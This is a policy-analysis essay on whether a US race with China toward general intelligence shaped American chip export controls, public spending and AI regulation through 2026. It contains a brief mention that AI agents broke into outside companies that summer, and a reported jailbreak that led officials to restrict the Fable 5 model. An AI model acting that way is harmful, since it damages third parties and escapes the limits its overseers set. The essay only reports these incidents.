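The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. It sets a performance threshold, requires a licence to export anything above it, and publishes its policy for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" it can approve sales that meet its conditions. The bureau can therefore open or close a market by changing the policy, without changing the threshold.

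The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't change a chip's TPP by counting simpler operations. Newer rules also use memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from memory, which often determines how fast the chip can run a finished model.

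In January 2026 the Bureau announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it would review sales to China case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Manufacturers' specifications give roughly these figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
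| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect than controls on chips. A Chinese laboratory can train a model within months of receiving new chips, whereas denying machines to a Chinese factory limits the country's chip supply for years. The machine controls therefore suit a long contest for technological leadership at least as well as a short race to general intelligence. They are also incomplete, since Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print circuits on chips, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

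### Tightening under Biden

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original threshold was based on both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links but nearly the same processing performance. For about a year, Chinese laboratories could legally buy chips well suited to training large models.

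The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023 with a new chip rule, whose threshold ignored link speed and so covered the H800. National Law Review (2023) describes this rule and two other new ones, one on manufacturing equipment and one that added companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is weak for training models but good for running them. It has about 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but more than 80 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

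In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the equipment controls with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a memo by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the new rule also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Without this memory, Chinese companies would find it harder to build substitutes for Nvidia's products.

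The Biden administration issued its most ambitious export rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Its stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which had never been enforced.

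The Diffusion Rule fits a race to general intelligence better than the other controls do, because its licence requirement for model weights is meant to protect the trained model itself. Fear of smuggling could explain the rule's limits on chip exports to third countries, but not this requirement. The requirement could still come from fear of cyberattacks or biological weapons, without any belief that the first country to reach general intelligence would dominate the rest.

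### The H20 and the H200

Trump's officials at first went further than Biden's. In April 2025 they required a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped its sale there. In July they promised Nvidia the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

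The January 2026 rule put that decision into effect. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, that the buyer will not use the chips for military purposes, and that an independent American laboratory has checked the chips' performance. China's total purchases of a chip, measured in TPP, can't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip. At that limit, China would have one of every three of those chips sold in the two countries. Its share of all advanced chips would be much smaller, since American customers can also buy Blackwell chips and their successors. The H200s must pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

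For months, few H200 chips reached China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that the number of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were still negligible. In August, China admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

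The trade was substantial by autumn, with Nvidia selling $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Much of the delay came from Chinese import restrictions, so the slow start is not evidence of American restraint. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, even pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

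### The reversal of November 2026

In mid-November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer accused of diverting chips to China. He returned 11 days later. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law seriously. The day after Huang resigned, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had spent months delaying restrictions on Megaspeed. AP's *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* quotes him as saying that Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s". The Commerce Department had been licensing the H200 for months, and that chip is above the H100 because it has the same processing performance but more and faster memory.

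Days later the Bureau restricted remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had apparently been able to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this gap to the 2023 rule, which did not expressly mention rented computing power, and to the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance's reported allowance of 100,000 H200s is more than 130 times that threshold.

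In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security states unusually plainly that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in its alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign of disagreement between departments and notes that the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations.

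On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Congress then moved to take some of the decisions away from the president. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It would also let Congress block licences, much as it can block arms sales.
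- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines.

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had gotten a milder measure removed from the same annual bill. As Eastland recounts, it would only have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

### What officials said and what they feared

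When the Biden administration announced the controls in October 2022, it said China was using advanced chips to build weapons, improve military decision-making and commit human rights abuses, including through surveillance. It didn't mention general intelligence. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. His aim was technological leadership, which went beyond keeping chips from the Chinese military but was not specifically about general intelligence.

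Transformer believes that concern about general intelligence was already part of the motive, and the backgrounds of the people involved give this some support. Citing Wired, it credits the groundwork to people including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, a former existential-risk researcher. They had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, where he argues for tighter controls. Buchanan advised the White House on AI until 2025, and after leaving he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that general intelligence would bring great economic, military and intelligence capabilities.

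But Buchanan gave that interview in March 2025, and Chhabra's Senate testimony for Anthropic dates from the same year. By then both men had seen two years of rapid progress after ChatGPT, which came out a month after the first controls. Their views in 2025 are poor evidence of what they believed when they designed the rules. The Axios reporters' conversations with Biden's senior officials have the same weakness, because they describe the administration at its end. The evidence better fits a gradual change, in which officials adopted the controls for military and technological reasons and some later came to value them as a way to keep China from reaching general intelligence first.

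The later rules fit that account, though they don't prove it. The administration may have closed the H800 gap and restricted high-bandwidth memory for military reasons alone. It may also have had military reasons to require licences for sales to ordinary Chinese companies, because a civilian buyer can pass chips, or the models trained on them, to the army.

The Trump administration's rules contain the word "superintelligence", but as a substitute for "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an executive order had replaced the older term with "Super Intelligence". The rule lists better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as dangers. It exempts the recommender systems of shops and social media companies, which suggests that the Bureau cares more about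 advanced models than about Chinese computing in general. But the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removes the licence requirement for model weights. Although the requirement was already unenforced, a government worried about the theft of a superintelligent system would have had reason to revive it.

People in Congress do speak of a race. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the remote-access rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", but he didn't say what the race was for.

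### Denying chips or selling them everywhere

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chips largely because they expect different futures. Amodei warns that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. If that could happen within a few years, every chip sold to a Chinese laboratory brings the danger closer, and Nvidia's earnings from the sale are trivial by comparison.

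Huang argues that the United States wins by spreading its technology. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". His best argument, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. This argument depends on the contest lasting long enough for Huawei to catch up.

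David Sacks took much the same view as Nvidia while he was Trump's AI adviser. He wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own chips. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that general intelligence is imminent, and Sacks's position makes sense on that assumption. If no decisive threshold is near, China's dependence on American chips gives the United States a long-term advantage.

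The case for denial also depends on whether the controls work. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The estimate comes from a commercial research firm, and smuggling is hard to measure, but Huang conceded in December that some chips had been diverted. Supporters of controls reply that this calls for better enforcement, but Washington had four years to provide it, and a bill on location tracking had still not become law in December 2026.

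### Would a government that believed in the race sell the chips?

A government convinced that general intelligence will decide everything would not sell its rival the chips needed to train it. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) similarly argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Biden's export controls were mostly consistent with that belief, although his administration took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800, and never stopped Chinese companies from renting chips. Trump's policy is inconsistent with it. Allowing sales of the H20 might be excusable because it is a chip for running models, but he also allowed sales of the H200, which Chinese laboratories can use to train frontier models.

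Sacks's argument about dependence is the usual defence of the sales. The H200 is also two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, so American laboratories would keep their advantage. But sales can preserve a lead in computing power only if they reduce China's supply of domestic chips by more than they add in imports. If China receives 600,000 H200s and therefore buys the equivalent of 200,000 fewer from Huawei over the next two years, it gains the equivalent of 400,000 H200s. Huawei may be weaker in 2030 as a result, but that would be too late to affect a race that ends in 2028. The defence therefore justifies the sales in a race to sell technology, but in a race to general intelligence it does so only if the finish is many years away. It also requires China to accept dependence, which the Chinese government has resisted by limiting imports.

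The other explanation is that trade bargaining intervened. Trump approved the H200 after meeting Xi, during a tariff truce that now runs to January 2027. Asked in November 2026 about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bargaining explains the timing of some decisions well, but it also suggests that policy does not follow from a race to general intelligence. A president can trade chips for a tariff deal if he sees them as one valuable export among several, but hardly if he thinks they decide who will dominate the world.

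The American government is also divided. Bessent wanted tighter controls while Kessler was reportedly hurrying approvals. Some of the officials behind the November rule may well believe in a race to general intelligence, but the public record doesn't show whether they do, because they published only military and security reasons for the rule, and it followed a smuggling scandal.

Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't want to stop Nvidia from selling what it makes, as the Indonesian news site JawaPos reports in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026). He said that if he is still in office in two or three years, he will let the company sell Blackwell chips to China, because Nvidia will have something newer by then. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also reports the remark. This is close to the approach Sullivan rejected in 2022, which was to stay a generation or two ahead and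 sell the older chips.

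## Has the race with China shaped US spending and regulation?

The race with China has influenced US regulation more than public spending. A government that expected general intelligence to settle its contest with China would spend public money to get there first and remove rules that slowed its own developers. In November 2024 an official commission asked Congress to fund such an effort, and Congress declined. In decisions about regulation, the race has usually been one argument among several and has seldom decided the outcome.

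### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

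The report's evidence about China is much more modest than its proposal for a Manhattan Project. It finds that China has advanced rapidly but is "having mixed success" in key aspects of AI. The United States leads in AI models and total computing power, and it and its allies lead in advanced chips. The technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. Those technologies include quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI.

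The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the full 793-page report the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that AGI appears only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support that claim. He compares it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

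Lovely doesn't claim to know that China was not racing, and the commissioners may have known more than the public report contains, since they received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex. But one commissioner, Michael Kuiken, later defended the proposal in a way that suggests it didn't rest on secret evidence. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected. Acting before the evidence arrives can be sensible when delay is harmful, but Kuiken's argument would have justified the same programme whatever China was doing.

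Lovely's article also reprints a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government would then know that AGI was possible and start a crash programme of its own. During its lead, the United States could sabotage or bomb that programme, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern saw no sign that anyone had chosen among these options, and doubted that Americans would be willing to carry out the violent ones. A believer in decisive strategic advantage could answer that superintelligence would arrive during the lead and decide the outcome. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control, he said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

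Congress never created the crash programme to reach AGI, and by March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had changed its emphasis. Its working paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the definition of AGI in a glossary, but its main worry is that Chinese factories gather valuable industrial data as they use AI. *Two Loops* warns that because open models need less computing power to run, China could build this advantage even if American controls kept it from training frontier models. A crash programme to reach AGI would do little to address this concern about the diffusion of AI.

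### What the government funded instead

Three federal documents from 2025 come closest to carrying out the Commission's idea:

| Document | What it sets in motion | Place of general intelligence | What the race is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July | Deregulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI | Not a goal | Global dominance, through the largest AI ecosystem |
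| Genesis Mission order, November | AI for research at the national laboratories | Not a goal | Global technology dominance |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, December | A Pentagon committee on advanced AI | A subject to study | No race declared, but the committee must assess rivals' progress |

The Action Plan, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race", says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race. The plan discusses China mainly as a competitor for influence over international standards and as a source of models that officials should check for political bias. A government could pursue everything in the plan without believing that AGI is possible.

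In the Genesis Mission order, President Trump used the Commission's metaphor for a different purpose, to launch a science programme aimed at faster discovery. He compared the effort with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and directed the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could train AI models for fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and biotechnology.

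The sums are also small for a crash programme. The budget law of July 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data and AI models, work that the Genesis Mission continues. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Private companies are paying for the American AI build-out. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about 5,000 times the department's $150 million in 2026, although that sum is not the whole federal budget for AI.

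The defence act is the only one of the three that treats AGI as a serious possibility. It requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than today's, including AGI, and to consider what adversaries are doing. Some members of Congress evidently wanted the armed forces to prepare. But a government sets up a committee to study AGI and write a report when it is unsure whether the first premise of the racing argument is true, whereas a government convinced of that premise would be buying chips.

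The race has probably affected military spending more directly. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems because "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote his view that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Hegseth was racing in the sense that he accepted a known danger for the sake of speed, but his race is to put existing AI into service, and military planners would want to win it even if AI stopped improving.

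### State laws and the attempts to stop them

The first large fight over frontier AI regulation took place in California in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that federal rules would protect America's lead in AI better than state ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, and he did not cite China.

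A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. If fear of China had decided the earlier veto, it should have given him more reason to veto SB 53 in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington. But SB 53 is a much lighter law, so Newsom may have thought both times that heavy rules would drive away an industry his state depends on. California's interest in keeping AI companies from moving to Texas is enough to explain that concern, without any fear of China.

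Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws cited the race with China much more openly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group calling it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

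That vote is good evidence of the argument's limits. Nearly every senator wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Arbel and Tokson quote the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, warning that a country that falls behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere". But Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and campaigners for children's safety and for musicians wanted to keep laws they had already won. Each group stood to lose something specific, and the moratorium's supporters could not show that any state law had helped a Chinese company.

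Supporters tried again that autumn to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order on state AI laws, citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. The order can't repeal those laws, but it directs the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatens some states with the loss of broadband money. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discusses it together with Trump's decision, announced three days earlier, to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. American companies disliked the state laws and Nvidia wanted the sale, so a wish to please the industry would explain both decisions, while fear of Chinese AI would explain only the order.

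The AI industry has also used the race with China as an argument in elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to oppose policies that would give China the advantage in AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models.

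Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway in December 2025, days after Trump's order. She first negotiated amendments that reduced the fines and brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. States continued to legislate in 2026, with SB 315 in Illinois and further AI laws in California that September. Opponents may have weakened some of these laws, but complaints about compliance costs explain that at least as well as arguments about China do. No state with a frontier safety bill appears to have dropped it because of the race.

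### The ninety-day review

The strongest evidence that the race changed a federal decision comes from May 2026. Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. White House officials drafted an executive order under which developers could choose to give national security agencies up to 90 days of access to such models before release. Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start.

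According to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each called the president to object to the order. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, and had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose it. The callers said even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones, according to a Semafor report cited in Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Trump gave much the same reason in public, telling reporters that "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

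Trump signed a new version on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the window fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a role in the consultations. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window.

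Tech Times, citing a source quoted by Axios, credits Sacks with securing the voluntary framework and the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, as well as the shorter window. But *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the same clause from the leaked May draft, so the phone calls did not produce it, though Sacks may have won it earlier. At most, the calls affected the 60-day window, gave the commerce secretary a new role, and caused a delay of less than two weeks.

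Even that much may not be due to China. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", and Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that he hadn't really wanted to regulate AI. Sacks had other objections too, including that a later administration might make the review compulsory. Trump might well have cancelled the ceremony even if the callers had talked only about red tape. Still, he named China within hours of the calls, and the text then moved in the direction the callers wanted. The race plausibly contributed to the shorter window, and the evidence for its influence is weaker for every other regulatory decision.

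AI executives all invoke the race with China, but they disagreed about whether three months of voluntary testing would make the US lose it. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the 90-day draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who were also building frontier models, opposed it. When Trump signed the 30-day version, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right", according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

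The callers' objection is reasonable if the race is for customers, but weak if it is to general intelligence. A review of this kind delays the release of a finished model while the developer can keep training the next one. If every model waited 90 days, each would reach customers three months late, but the delays would not add up, because the reviews would overlap with work on later models. Against a Chinese competitor six months behind, the American lead in products on sale would fall once, from six months to three. The lead inside the laboratories would stay at six months or might even grow, since Chinese developers learn a great deal from released American models.

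The final text of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions China, AGI or a race. It refers once to "global AI dominance", mentions threats and adversaries only in general terms, and is otherwise mostly about defending computer networks. The 30-day period also starts earlier than many news reports implied, because it runs before a developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", which may be well before public release.

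Trump was already inclined to accept the argument about China when it persuaded him in May, but his voters were not asking for lighter rules. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to make testing mandatory. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its poll may somewhat overstate support for them. Kahn also reports that other polls find most Americans, including most Republicans, fear what AI will do to jobs, education and children's mental health.

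### Restrictions that went ahead

The same administration also held back American models when it saw a security risk. It stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Then, ten days after Trump signed the June order, Anthropic took its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline after three days on sale. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to the model in a private letter, apparently because of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Schneider describes Fable 5 as the most powerful model in the world at the time.

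A government thinking only about market share would hardly have restricted its leading product this way. The letter could fit a race to general intelligence, because it denied a powerful model to foreigners, including Chinese laboratories. But the ban also covered Canadians, and the reported trigger was a security flaw. Officials seem to have reacted to an immediate danger, and that time nobody with influence over the president talked them out of it.

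Pressure for binding rules grew after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside companies. Trump resisted it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, says he refused because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China. Congress did not act either. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards. The race may not explain Congress's inaction, since Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, for reasons that had little to do with China.

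On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also promised never to "stifle" AI. Days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI, so neither name is evidence of a programme to build superintelligence.

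Under the accord, as under the June order, companies accept scrutiny on condition that it isn't compulsory. The China argument may have helped keep the accord voluntary, but the companies' preference for voluntary rules and Trump's dislike of compulsory ones would have had the same effect. The accord shows that the race did not rule out all oversight, even under a president who talks about the race constantly.

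### Would lighter rules keep the United States ahead?

Even if the race has changed only a few rules, people who cite it may be right that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a paper by law professor Gilad Abiri, calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down substantially, and that the lead adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

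Abiri rejects all three. He answers the first by citing a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That figure dates from early 2025, and a gap in scores is hard to translate into time. Estimates from late 2026 still put China six or seven months behind, so the United States still leads, but not comfortably. He answers the second by arguing that good rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Most of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where a review of the evidence found generally small effects on competitiveness. Those findings are only weak evidence of what testing software before release would cost.

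China is a closer comparison. Lovely cites the researcher Matt Sheehan's judgement that Beijing is "leading the way in AI regulation", and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite complying with those rules and being short of chips. The rules may have slowed them, but have plainly not kept them from competing.

Arbel and Tokson focus on how fast knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Every competitor nonetheless learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its followers too. But they acknowledge that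 American stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have kept their leads for decades, because those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy.

They consider self-improving AI the strongest argument for a durable lead, but argue that a rival would soon catch up unless the returns to self-improvement were exponential. Even exponential returns would not be enough, because in the growth equation a leader pulls away only if the feedback *p* is above 1. They also write that there is no finish line, but anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion will disagree. Their argument that knowledge leaks doesn't help a country that falls behind in a year when the leader's abilities multiply.

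The strongest argument for light regulation holds even without an intelligence explosion. American rules bind only developers who operate or sell in the United States. If a rule holds back an American model with a dangerous ability, and a Chinese laboratory releases an open-weight model with the same ability six months later, the rule has delayed the danger by six months at most, and the United States may have lost customers and influence over standards. Arbel and Tokson concede that American superiority has real benefits "on the margin". Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, also acknowledge its drawbacks. Developers that take part release their models later than those that don't. Government testers could be overwhelmed, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help choose the trusted partners could favour some companies over others.

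They think a modest rule is worth those drawbacks, partly because the alternative may be a rule made in a panic. If an AI system causes a serious attack before the government has a procedure for reviewing models, they expect officials to improvise something harsher. The treatment of Fable 5 a few weeks after they wrote gives this some support. A private letter with immediate effect probably disrupted Anthropic more than a 30-day review would have.

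The defence also justifies less than its users tend to claim, because it is a reason to avoid a rule only to the extent that the rule causes delay. A 90-day wait might use up half of a six-month lead in released products, which is a serious objection to that rule. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, which takes some staff time but hardly delays their models. Yet the moratorium that the House passed in the name of beating China would have suspended both kinds of law for ten years.

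## Is the Chinese government aiming at general intelligence?

The argument for racing holds only if China is trying to reach general intelligence or soon will be. China's leaders have published detailed plans for AI since 2017. General AI appears most prominently in the five-year plan that the national legislature passed in March 2026, which directs officials to explore ways of developing it. The published plans give no date for general AI and make no agency responsible for it, but they set percentage targets and deadlines for spreading AI through the economy. People who study Chinese policy disagree about whether the plans reflect the government's real priorities, and about whether the Chinese term for general AI means what Americans mean by AGI.

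### What the plans commit the state to

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to pass 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The scientific goals were much less specific. They included breakthroughs in fields such as brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence, and combinations of people and machines whose learning might match or exceed human levels. The plan set no test for whether a machine had reached general intelligence.

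The State Council also wanted a "first-mover advantage" in AI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interprets this as a lead that would keep growing, because AI may learn to produce better versions of itself. If the State Council meant that, it accepted the second premise of the racing argument five years before ChatGPT. But business people use the phrase about almost any new market, and the plan's opening and list of principles use it alongside original research and national competitiveness and don't mention self-improving machines.

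The spending that followed was modest. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented speakers, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic put the cost of the state's "AI megaproject" at only $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects.

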